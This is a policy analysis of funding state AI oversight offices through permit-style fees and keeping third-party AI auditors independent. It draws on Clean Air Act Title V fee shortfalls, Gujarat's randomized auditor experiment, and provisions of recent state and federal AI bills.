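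The other source is fees from the companies that hold permits. The most developed example is Title V of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990. It requires the largest sources of air pollution, such as refineries and power plants, to hold an operating permit that collects all the air rules they must follow in one document. The state renews each permit every five years. Fees from permit holders must cover all reasonable costs of the program, and the state may not spend them on anything else or supplement them with general taxes. If EPA formally notifies a state that its program is deficient and the state does not fix it within 18 months, EPA must take over the program.

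Fees should protect an agency's budget from a legislature that wants to save money, and they make polluters pay for their own supervision. How well fees do this depends on what the state charges for.

### Why fee income falls as the air gets cleaner

When Title V began, EPA presumed that a state was collecting enough in fees if it charged at least $25 per ton of pollution. EPA adjusts that rate for inflation every September (EPA, *Permit Fees*), and it is $65.38 for the year ending in August 2026, according to an EPA memo (Sugerik, 2025). States may use another method, and many do.

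Suppose a state has 100 large plants that together emit 40,000 tons a year. At $65.38 a ton, they pay about $2.6 million, enough for 20 staff at $130,000 each. Over the next few years, the plants install better filters and switch from coal to gas, and emissions fall by 40 percent to 24,000 tons. The fees now bring in about $1.57 million, enough for 12 staff. The state still has 100 permits to renew and 100 plants to inspect, and it also has to check that the new filters work. To keep all 20 staff, it would have to raise the fee to about $108 a ton.

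Adjusting the fee per ton for inflation doesn't solve this, because the program still loses money as the policy reduces the number of tons.

Rhode Island avoids the shortfall by setting its charge per ton to cover its costs. For fiscal 2027, the state's environmental agency needed $651,183 (Rhode Island DEM, 2026). It counted two small plants as 10 tons each, added the 2,058.56 tons from the larger ones, and divided its costs by the total to get a charge of $313.29 a ton. That is nearly five times EPA's rate, because a small state has fewer tons over which to spread the cost. If the larger plants halved their emissions and costs stayed the same, the charge would rise to about $621. The charge can also fall. The preliminary figure for fiscal 2023 was $467.27 a ton (Rhode Island DEM, 2022).

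Most agencies did not adjust so smoothly. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced EPA Oversight Needed to Address Risks From Declining Clean Air Act* (2014) surveyed nine of the country's largest permitting agencies, which held 45 percent of all Title V permits. From 2008 to 2012, they spent $672 million on the program and collected $603 million in fees, a shortfall of $69 million. Fees did not cover costs in 28 of the agencies' 45 yearly accounts, and Illinois, Louisiana and New York fell short every year. Six of the nine agencies had cut staff.

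A one-year shortfall breaks no rule, since an agency can cover it with surplus fees from earlier years. The agencies also reported the figures themselves, and the investigators did not check all of them. It is more troubling that when the investigators asked all ten EPA regions to name any agency that was collecting too little, none did.

The decline continued. NACAA (2015), the national association of state and local air agencies, attributed the shortfalls to emissions reductions at major plants. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Title V Program Needs to Address Ongoing Fee Issues* (2022) found that nine of the ten regions now described falling revenue as a key challenge. Some regions also reported that state legislatures had taken surplus Title V money for other purposes, such as closing a state budget gap. Agencies had relied on those surpluses to get through bad years.

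Missouri shows how a surplus can help. Its Title V program ran a deficit of about $481,000 in fiscal 2023 and $177,000 in 2024, and covered both from old savings, according to EPA's *FY25 Title V Operating Permit Fee Evaluation* (2025). That gave the state time to raise its per-ton and application fees and to spread the cost across all permit holders instead of relying on a few large emitters. EPA also found that Missouri had been dividing staff time between Title V and other work using estimates from 2014, which makes it hard to know whether fees cover the program's costs.

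Other states have begun to charge plants for regulatory work as well as emissions. In July 2026, Iowa added a base fee of $5,000 a year for each permit holder, on top of $72 a ton and $130 for each hour that staff spend reviewing an application (Iowa DNR 2026). Before the change, a plant that cut its emissions from 100 tons to 50 would have halved its yearly fee. Now its fee would fall by about 30 percent, from $12,200 to $8,600. In Mississippi, an advisory council recommended combining $27 a ton with a charge based on how many standards a plant must meet, according to the state's environmental agency (MDEQ 2026). The number of standards is a reasonable measure of how long a plant takes to inspect.

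Oregon sharply raised both its base fee and its per-ton fee for permit holders, to $16,002 and $121 by 2024. Oregon DEQ, which runs the program, noted that it could have handed the program to EPA but kept it so that companies and residents would not face a change of regulator.

### State budgets and staff since 2010

A December 2025 study by Kelderman and colleagues at the Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, compared each state's spending on pollution control in 2010 and 2024. After inflation, spending fell in 27 states, including by 71 percent in Mississippi, 61 percent in South Dakota, and 33 percent in Texas. Staff numbers fell in 31 states, which together lost 3,725 positions, about 13 percent of their total.

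*State of Decline* reports that 17 states added 4,583 positions, more than the other states cut, so state agencies as a whole ended the period with about 860 more staff. California alone added 2,769, and the remaining states together had a net loss of about 1,900. The cuts did not follow party lines, since Connecticut, Illinois and New York all made large ones.

Some state agencies lost staff while their workload grew. Louisiana cut its staff from 933 to 711 between 2010 and 2024, and the number of plants with air permits rose by 29 percent from 2016 to 2024. Louisiana also lets a company pay for state employees' overtime to speed up the review of its permit application, which Anne Rolfes, who runs a local environmental group, called an inherent conflict. A head count also doesn't capture the loss of experienced staff. In Texas, the number of staff barely changed, but 30 percent of them had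 been there for less than two years. A former employee told Kelderman and colleagues that people learned what they could and then took that knowledge to private consulting firms.

The study covers only each state's main environmental agency, so it misses work that other bodies do, such as the Texas Railroad Commission's oversight of oil and gas wells. Comparing two years can mislead if one was unusual, and only 18 of the 27 declines were part of a long-term downward trend. Nearly all the jobs that Kansas appears to have lost belonged to a laboratory that moved to another division. The researchers sent their figures to every state for comment, and eleven replied.

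An agency's budget and staff can also move in opposite directions. Nebraska's budget fell by 17 percent while its staff grew by 25 percent, and Arkansas's budget grew while its staff shrank. Kelderman and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure is enough to predict how well an agency performs, partly because electronic permits and remote sensors let fewer people do more. Budgets are still a useful warning sign and are easy to collect, but judging what the money buys requires looking at what inspectors achieve.

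### What an extra inspection buys

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where the same economists also ran an experiment on private auditors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's environmental regulator, which doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and left it unchanged for a comparison group. The experiment assigned the extra inspections at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them.

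Doubling inspections improved compliance only slightly at the plants that received the extra visits, which suggests that a shortage of inspections was not the main problem. The researchers suspected that the extra visits were going to the wrong plants, since the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials chose.

The experiment both added inspections and took away officials' choice of which plants received the added ones. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has imperfect information about how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They set the model's key values using the experiment's results. They found that half of the plants got fewer than one of the regulator's own inspections a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the model,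 inspections that officials assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Suppose 10 of a region's 100 plants are far over their pollution limits. An inspector who visits 20 plants at random will find two of them on average. An inspector who uses last year's readings and calls from neighbors to choose 20 plants might find six, at no greater cost, but would still miss four. The Gujarat study likewise found that the state's regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

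The threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model being roughly right. An American agency with better data and different penalties might get a different number. Discretion also lets officials choose whom to leave alone, a risk that random assignment avoids. In Gujarat, officials seem to have used their discretion mostly to find polluters.

This makes the turnover in Texas look more serious than a stable head count suggests, because new staff do not yet know which plants to worry about. It also means a legislature with money for ten more inspectors should consider spending some of it on sensors or better records.

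### The offices that hold the AI duties

Like Illinois, California and New York have given their new AI work to existing agencies. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law sets up an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The attorneys general enforce the three laws with lawyers who also handle matters such as consumer fraud.

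If five companies qualify under the Illinois law, the state will get 20 quarterly risk summaries and five audit reports a year, plus any incident reports. One person could log them all. It will be harder to judge whether a filing makes sense, and to do so quickly in an emergency. The 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents is only useful if someone who understands the report is on duty when it arrives. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Emergency agencies already run desks like this, which is a good reason to choose them, but their duty officers know about floods and chemical spills rather than AI.

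The federal plans include more money. The June House draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2029, and the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office adds that the center could also collect fees from licensed auditors and large developers. The $100 million is less than the $113 million that Vermont spent on its environmental agency in 2024. It is also not guaranteed, because an authorization only permits spending, and Congress must then provide the money in a separate law each year. The amount provided can differ greatly from the amount authorized, as it has with grants to state environmental agencies.

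The same summary lists no grants to help state attorneys general use the powers the draft gave them. If the draft had become law in 2027, its three-year suspension of state laws on AI development would have ended in 2030, just after the federal money ran out.

All of these bodies need the same few people. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale is a little under $200,000 a year, while the leading labs advertise research jobs that start at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. The June draft exempted CAISI from that scale but let the Labor Department hire up to 20 AI experts only at the scale's top grade, so the two would have competed for staff on different terms. Private auditors will also be hiring, to do the work that companies promised the White House. A state office pays from its own scale and would probably have the most trouble hiring.

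A state agency can reduce the number of technical staff it needs. A lawyer can check whether a company met its deadlines without their help. Two or three states could share one group of technical staff, or borrow them from CAISI or a university for a few months a year. Texas's experience suggests planning for staff to leave after two years and keeping records that let the next evaluator continue their work.

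### A hypothetical budget for a state AI office

A hypothetical state office oversees five frontier developers and is funded entirely by their fees. All figures here are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to add up.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Four technical evaluators at $350,000, including benefits | $1,400,000 |
| Three lawyers and investigators at $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Two analysts for filings and incident reports at $150,000 | $300,000 |
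| Secure offices, computers and administration | $700,000 |
| Testing and site visits, $200,000 for each developer | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $4,000,000 |

Each developer pays $800,000. That is 0.16 percent of revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law, so the fee is not much of a burden. But $3 million of the total cost is fixed regardless of the number of developers, and the total falls by only $200,000 when a developer leaves.

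A developer would still owe the fee if it moved its headquarters, but it could stop training frontier models, drop below the size threshold, withdraw from the state or merge with a rival. The table shows what happens to the budget if the office does not change its fees after setting them.

| Event | Fee income | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer leaves, all paying equal fees | $3,200,000 | $3,800,000 | $600,000 |
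| Two developers merge but keep all their models, all paying equal fees | $3,200,000 | $4,000,000 | $800,000 |
| The largest developer leaves, having paid 40 percent of all fees | $2,400,000 | $3,800,000 | $1,400,000 |

In the last case, the gap equals the cost of all four evaluators. The state might prefer to charge by revenue because it seems fairer to smaller companies. A merger also wouldn't reduce revenue-based fees, since the merged company would pay for both halves. But these fees make the office depend heavily on one company. Equal fees limit that dependence but bring in less money after a merger. Iowa's mix of a base fee and a variable one is a sensible compromise here too.

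Rhode Island's method would close the gap after a year. With four developers left and a cost of $3.8 million, each would pay $950,000, which they could afford. The office would still need savings to cover the first year. Charging each of the original five developers an extra 10 percent would have raised $400,000 a year, enough to cover the $600,000 gap after 18 months. The law would have to stop the legislature from spending those savings on something else, as some legislatures did with Title V fees.

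A large state air program has hundreds or thousands of permit holders, so one late payment has little effect on its budget. This office gets a fifth of its money from each developer, so a company that disputes its fee in court could delay an inspection of its own models. Developers should therefore pay in advance into a common fund, at a rate set by law. Unlike companies in Louisiana, they should not be able to pay for a particular review. The state should also guarantee the budget from general taxes. Title V forbids this for air programs, but a state should not copy that rule for an office with only five payers.

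### Testing an AI office before and after it starts

If Congress ever authorizes states to run part of a federal AI program, it could ask them to demonstrate their capacity as well as submit a plan. The federal regulator could give the state office an old audit report with a few planted errors, such as a test the company promised but never ran, and see whether the office finds them within 30 days. The regulator could also ask for a five-year budget that accounts for losing the office's largest payer. A state legislature could run the same exercise on its own agency now, and Illinois has just over a year to do so before its first audits begin.

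The lead-paint case suggests that the law itself should define the terms of oversight after delegation. It could define "periodic" as every year, name the one federal office responsible, and list the changes a state must report within a month, such as an evaluator's post that has been vacant for 90 days or fee income below 90 percent of costs. Setting specific numbers matters more than which numbers are chosen. The Gujarat case suggests also checking how the state agency uses its staff, because two evaluators who know which of a company's models to worry about could be more useful than four who work through the same checklist at every company.

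## Choosing and paying third-party auditors

A state evaluator earns the same salary whether or not a developer likes the report. Illinois, however, will rely on private auditors from 2028, and SB 315 leaves each developer to choose and hire its own. In most private auditing, the audited firm likewise picks the auditor, pays it and decides each year whether to use it again, while the regulator who depends on the report has no part in the deal.

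### When a soft report pays

Suppose an auditor finds something that its client would rather not see in writing. It can report the problem plainly or tone it down. Let *V* be the profit the auditor expects to lose by being plain, which is mostly future work from this client. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a toned-down report, and *L* the profit the auditor loses if that happens. Toning it down pays when

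*V* > *p* × *L*

Suppose an audit firm makes $500,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the account for four more years, so *V* is $2 million. If a regulator caught it filing a false report, it would lose a license worth $10 million in future profit. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $500,000, so the firm expects to be $1.5 million better off filing a false report than an honest one. A regulator can change this by raising the chance of discovery above 20 percent or the penalty above $40 million. It can also take away the developer's power to reward or dismiss the auditor, which brings *V* close to zero, so that even a 5 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a false report.

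A small market makes the problem worse. Suppose the firm audits only five developers, each worth $2 million to it. The most it can lose is its whole business, worth $10 million. If one harsh report would drive away all five clients, *V* would also be $10 million, and honesty would not pay unless dishonesty were certain to be discovered. A big accounting firm with thousands of other clients has far more to lose from a scandal, although it probably knows less about AI.

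### The old audit system in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid changes their reports comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since a 1996 court order, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution from the plant's chimney and drain, and sends a report to both the plant and the regulator.

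On paper, the safeguards were strict. Each audit team needed four people with relevant science or engineering degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

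The regulator, the plants and the auditors all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300 (at the time's exchange rate of about 50 rupees to the dollar). Plants that stayed in the old system paid about $480 on average, but an honest audit of a textile mill, the study's most common kind of plant, cost about $800, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Plant owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped because nobody followed up on them. The penalty for lying was severe, but there was almost no chance of being caught.

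### What the experiment changed

The researchers selected small and medium plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half of them to new rules. After removing plants that turned out not to need an audit, they had 473 left, 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

Under the new rules, a plant had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit plus a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then visited the plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings. These repeat measurements, which the study calls back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. The colleges never competed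 for this audit work.

In the second year, the researchers also based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per plant, the next quarter $800, and the most accurate half $1,050. The average stayed at $900, so the bonus did not raise the total cost.

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with measured pollution in both groups.

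### False reports fell by about 80 percent

The table shows, according to each source, the share of pollution readings within the legal limit across eight air and water pollutants. The figures are calculated from the study's estimates and rounded.

| Share of readings within the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
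| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, 29 percent of all readings falsely showed a plant meeting its limit. The new rules cut that share by about four fifths.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants kept dust from their boiler chimneys within the limit, and that 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Back-checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit and only 19 percent in that narrow range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. The auditors probably skipped the measurement and wrote down a number that would attract no attention.

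Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported more violations at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from honest firms signing up for the new system. The estimate is less precise when the researchers compare the same firm's readings with the back-checks, because fewer plants had both an audit reading and a back-check. The new rules did not end false reporting, and auditors still placed 39 percent of dust readings in the narrow band, against 14 percent in the back-checks.

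### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a survey team took samples at 408 of the plants. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 61 milligrams per liter, roughly twice the legal limit. Plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per liter. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

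Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant more than ten times over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for plants less than one and a half times over.

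A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the measured difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the overall fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, since the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants. They also estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

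This part of the experiment matters as much for AI law as the fall in false reports, because an honest audit changes a company's behavior only if someone with the power to punish the company reads the audit and acts on it.

### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show which reform caused the 80 percent reduction, because the plants got random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks as one package. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately and still measure its effect. A legislature that adopts only back-checks, or only pooled fees, can't assume it will get the same reduction.

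The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Accuracy pay started a year after the rest, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at that point. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. Auditors under the old rules became more accurate when colleges had recently rechecked one of their plants, which is tentative evidence that back-checks help.

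The higher fee probably did little by itself. The new rules raised the fee by only about $420 per plant, while doing the full work cost an auditor about $520 more than skipping the samples. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing numbers would usually have made more money than one who did the full work, at least until a back-check.

Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to expect the parts to depend on each other. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business, even with some back-checks. If a regulator assigns auditors but lets plants bargain over the price, the fee may not cover the cost of sampling. And if nobody checks the audits, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor.

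The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors too. Gujarat's regulator also oversaw around 20,000 plants and faced outright fabrication, which may be rarer in a small American market under close press attention. Still, auditors filed false reports under the old rules even though those rules included licensing, a workload cap, a rotation rule and heavy penalties, which is more than most AI bills contain.

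### Car tests and factory audits

Researchers have studied two other groups of auditors on a much larger scale, though without random assignment. Most American states that test car emissions leave the job to private garages, and the car's owner picks the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined how competition between garages affects the results, using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car.

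Car owners want to pass their emissions tests, but it is illegal for garages to sell them a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that garages are most tempted to be lenient where rules stop them from competing on price, since leniency is then one of the few ways left to attract customers. A link between competition and pass rates would not prove much by itself, because areas with many garages might simply have newer cars. The argument is more convincing because garages also lose customers when they fail cars.

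Who chooses the auditor matters for proposals to improve AI auditing by licensing many competing auditors, as Andrew Freedman of Fathom favors. A longer list gives developers more chances to find a lenient auditor if they choose, but it helps if a regulator chooses, because no single auditor becomes indispensable. Duflo and colleagues note that concentrated markets have an advantage, because a few large auditors have more reputation to protect. They add that recent American financial history suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

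Clothing and electronics brands also hire private auditors to check factories for unsafe conditions and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studies what influences those auditors' findings. Human Rights Watch reports that the study's data cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006. According to the summary in Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), audits found fewer violations when the factory paid for them than when the brand did. They also found fewer when the same team had visited before, when the team had less training or experience, and when everyone on it was a man.

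The payment result helps with the question the Gujarat design leaves open because it concerns payment specifically. But it is weaker evidence in another way, since factories that pay for their own audits may be better run. Similarly, a team on its second visit may find less because the factory fixed what the team found the first time. Interviews suggest that pressure is at least part of the explanation. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that where suppliers appointed and paid them, people had asked them to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and pass them on orally or in separate emails.

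Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as the inequality implies.

### Who picks the auditor under AI law

Illinois has kept the basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the developer hires its own auditor and can choose another one the next year. The main difference is that five large companies will get more scrutiny than hundreds of textile mills did, and the attorney general will receive each report. But the company passes the report to the state, so the state may never learn what was in the draft. The factory auditors' experience suggests requiring the auditor to send its report to the state on the same day as to the company, along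 with any finding it dropped after the company objected.

California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Among other things, the agency must consider whether an IVO is free of the assessed company's control and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but may not agree to terms that make the payment depend on the result.

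That ban stops the crudest deal, a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't affect repeat business, which is *V* in the inequality. Plants in Gujarat didn't need to mention the result in a contract, since they could hire a different auditor if they disliked a report.

The market-rate rule could also leave auditors with too little money to do a thorough audit. In Gujarat, the market rate was about 60 percent of what an honest audit cost. If a thorough AI audit costs $2 million and competition drives the price down to $1.2 million, an auditor paid the market rate would have to skip $800,000 of work to break even. A minimum fee based on the hours and computing that a full audit takes would guard against this.

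California should also make clear that its ban on payment that depends on "results" allows accuracy bonuses like Gujarat's. Gujarat's bonus depended on whether a reading matched a second measurement, whatever the reading was, but someone could still read the ban as covering it.

Two other features of SB 813 weaken it as a safeguard. First, it does not require anyone to hire an IVO. An audit would mainly help a company in court, where the law makes it relevant but not conclusive in a case alleging that the company's AI caused harm. A company that buys audits for that purpose wants favorable ones. Second, each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not on how many of its clients it found at fault. After several years, those figures could reveal an IVO that had never found a problem.

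An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have set up a separate commission on AI standards and safety. That specialist body could have assigned auditors, but the final law gives the work to a general agency.

Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer must retain a third party for its yearly audit, and neither may hold shares or another financial interest in the other. The developer may still pay the auditor. A large consulting contract could be a bigger temptation for the auditor than shares, but it isn't clear whether it would count as a financial interest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress restricted the other services that financial auditors could sell to their audit clients. An AI bill could similarly restrict the testing, security work and advice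 that auditors sell to the developers they audit.

The July bill goes further for IVOs, which would assess the very largest developers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. An IVO can lose its license if a model it verified turns out not to be adequately safeguarded, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This penalty discourages soft reports, but the chance of discovery may still be low, because a weak safeguard can go unnoticed for years if nobody attacks it. If events expose only 1 percent of soft reports, an auditor whose license is worth $10 million has an expected loss of $100,000 from writing one, far less than the $2 million account in the example above.

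The November revision of the FRONTIER Act would create ways for the government to assign evaluators, the change closest to the Gujarat experiment. The SAFE AI Act would avoid the conflict by having government evaluators do the testing.

The White House accord has the weakest terms. Six companies are choosing their own auditors this month, with no agency to recheck the work and no penalty for a poor audit. An auditor that learns a company's systems in 2027 will also be the obvious choice for the Illinois audit in 2028, which gives it a strong reason to keep its client happy in the first year.

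Money can also bias an auditor who doesn't intend to cheat. The management scholar Max Bazerman and co-authors, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. AI audits leave plenty of room for this bias because an auditor deciding whether a safeguard is "adequate" can lean toward the client without writing anything false, whereas an auditor in Gujarat had to invent a number to mislead the regulator. A second AI auditor who disagreed couldn't easily show that the first was dishonest, so cheating is also less likely to be caught.

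### Five developers and a handful of auditors

Gujarat's approach may be hard to copy for frontier AI. The researchers there had 18 audit firms in the first year and 27 in the second to cover a couple of hundred plants, and each audit took about three days on site. Frontier AI has around five developers and perhaps a handful of outside groups able to judge their models. An auditor may need months to understand one developer's systems, and some of the qualified groups will have worked for developers already. A developer that must show an outside auditor its security arrangements also has more to lose than a dye factory that lets one sample its wastewater.

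These are good reasons not to copy the design exactly, but they don't justify letting firms choose their own auditors. Random assignment matters mainly because it takes that choice away from the audited firm. With five developers, a regulator could also do this by assigning the auditors by hand.

Longer assignments, which Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest for complex audits, spread the cost of learning a developer's systems over more years. Suppose an auditor spends $600,000 learning the systems and then $1.4 million a year on the audit. If the regulator changes auditors every year, each audit costs $2 million. The average falls to $1.6 million with a three-year term and $1.52 million with a five-year term, so most of the saving comes by the third year. The factory study, however, gives a reason not to leave the same team in place indefinitely.

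Lawmakers tend to propose rotation by itself. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors before Congress passed its 2002 accounting law, which left it out. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors misreported anyway. A term limit restricts repeat business with one client, but other clients can still choose a lenient auditor when the term ends. In a market of five developers, an auditor would soon be looking for work from those it had not yet audited. Rotation therefore needs to be combined with assigning auditors, so that developers don't choose their own.

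Pooling fees is easier with few firms than with many. The common fund suggested above for a state AI office could also pay auditors, with developers contributing at a rate set by law. A developer would know roughly how much of the fund it had contributed, but it couldn't withhold the money after a bad report. The auditors' fee would have to cover the cost of a full audit, as Gujarat's did.

A shortlist would partly address the concern about secrets and conflicts of interest. The regulator could name four approved auditors, let the developer object to one, and choose at random from the rest. But if developers could object without giving a reason, much of the original problem would return. With four auditors and five contracts, each auditor can expect an average of 1.25 contracts, worth about $1.9 million if each contract brings in $500,000 a year in profit for three years. If every developer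 rejected the strictest auditor, that auditor would lose all of this, which is almost exactly the *V* in the first example. Developers should therefore have to give a specific reason, such as the auditor's paid work for a rival or a past leak, and the regulator should decide whether to accept it.

Rotating auditors makes secrecy harder to protect, because using three auditors over nine years gives more people access than using one. But any useful audit requires showing sensitive material to outsiders, even if the developer likes the auditor, so much of the protection has to come from how auditors handle the material. For instance, they could work only on the developer's premises and machines and take no copies away.

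Whoever assigns auditors can also pressure them. The natural body to do the assigning is CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An official who can assign a friendly auditor to a favored company, or a hostile one to a critic, has a different kind of conflict of interest. A public lottery leaves less room for such steering than choosing auditors by hand, and it works even with four auditors in the pool.

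### A version for the next two years

Suppose there are five developers and four approved auditors. The regulator assigns auditors by lot for staggered three-year terms, so that one or two developers change auditors each year. No auditor takes more than two developers. The fund pays each auditor a flat fee, and only the regulator can end a term early. During the term and for two years afterwards, the auditor sells nothing else to any of the five developers. Otherwise, a developer could later reward a lenient report with a consulting contract.

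The four groups would have to give up other work for developers, and some of the best might refuse, so the fee may need to be well above the cost of the audit to keep them. If only two groups accept, the lottery is close to meaningless, and testing by government staff looks better. With four, the scheme is workable, and the accuracy bonus could be added for questions with checkable answers, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised.

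Large customers, such as federal agencies or hospital chains, could also help before any law passes by making it a condition of the contract that they hire the auditor themselves. In the factory study, audits found more when the buyer paid, and large customers are the closest equivalent to that buyer. They would care about whether the product was safe for their own use, though, so this would do less about dangers to everyone else.

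The six companies in the White House accord are still signing contracts, so they could adopt some of these terms now. A company could hire its auditor for three years, give up the right to dismiss it early, pay each year's fee in advance, and let the auditor send its full report straight to the government. The company could then not dismiss the auditor over a bad report during those three years. But it would still have picked the auditor, and the auditor would still hope for more work afterward.

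## Accrediting auditors and checking their work

An independent auditor can still write a bad report if it doesn't understand the subject well enough or if the company withholds important records. A regulator that relies on private auditors has to decide who may do the work, what they may see, who gets their reports, how many reports to recheck, and when to remove an auditor. Massachusetts has been making these decisions for more than thirty years in a program for cleaning up polluted land.

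### Licensed cleanup professionals in Massachusetts

In the 1980s, Massachusetts's environmental agency, MassDEP, supervised the cleanup of oil and chemical spills itself. By the early 1990s, it had thousands of sites on its list and too few staff to approve each step. In 1993, the state passed most of this supervision to private experts called licensed site professionals. The owner of a polluted site hires one to investigate it, direct the cleanup and sign an opinion that the result meets the state's standards. At most sites, no official has to approve that opinion before the owner sells the land or builds on it.

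A separate state board grants the licenses. Applicants need years of experience with cleanups and must pass an exam, and license holders must keep up their training to renew. The rules of conduct put the public ahead of the client. An opinion must mention data that point to a different conclusion, and a professional who discovers an imminent hazard must make sure the state knows about it, even if the client doesn't want that. Since the owner chooses and pays the professional, the state's main leverage is the threat of revoking the license.

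Massachusetts could write an exam because it had rules to test people on, including numerical limits for chemicals in soil and groundwater. It also had engineers and geologists who already did this work.

### Who may audit an AI developer

AI has no such rulebook yet. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to California's proposed register of AI auditors, arguing that the field lacked audit standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a legislative analysis, replied that New York City's law on hiring software had already produced several auditing firms. That is a fair answer for hiring tools, but it does not help much with frontier models, because a firm that compares pass rates for job applicants has no particular skill in judging whether a model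 could help someone build a weapon.

California passed the register anyway, in a changed form. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open it by January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by state law without registering. Auditors must provide information about themselves, pay a yearly fee and show their registration number in their advertising. The public can report misconduct to the agency. Registration is mandatory, but an incompetent firm can register as easily as a competent one.

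Even a simple list of auditors costs money to run. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large consulting firm could easily pay that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to.

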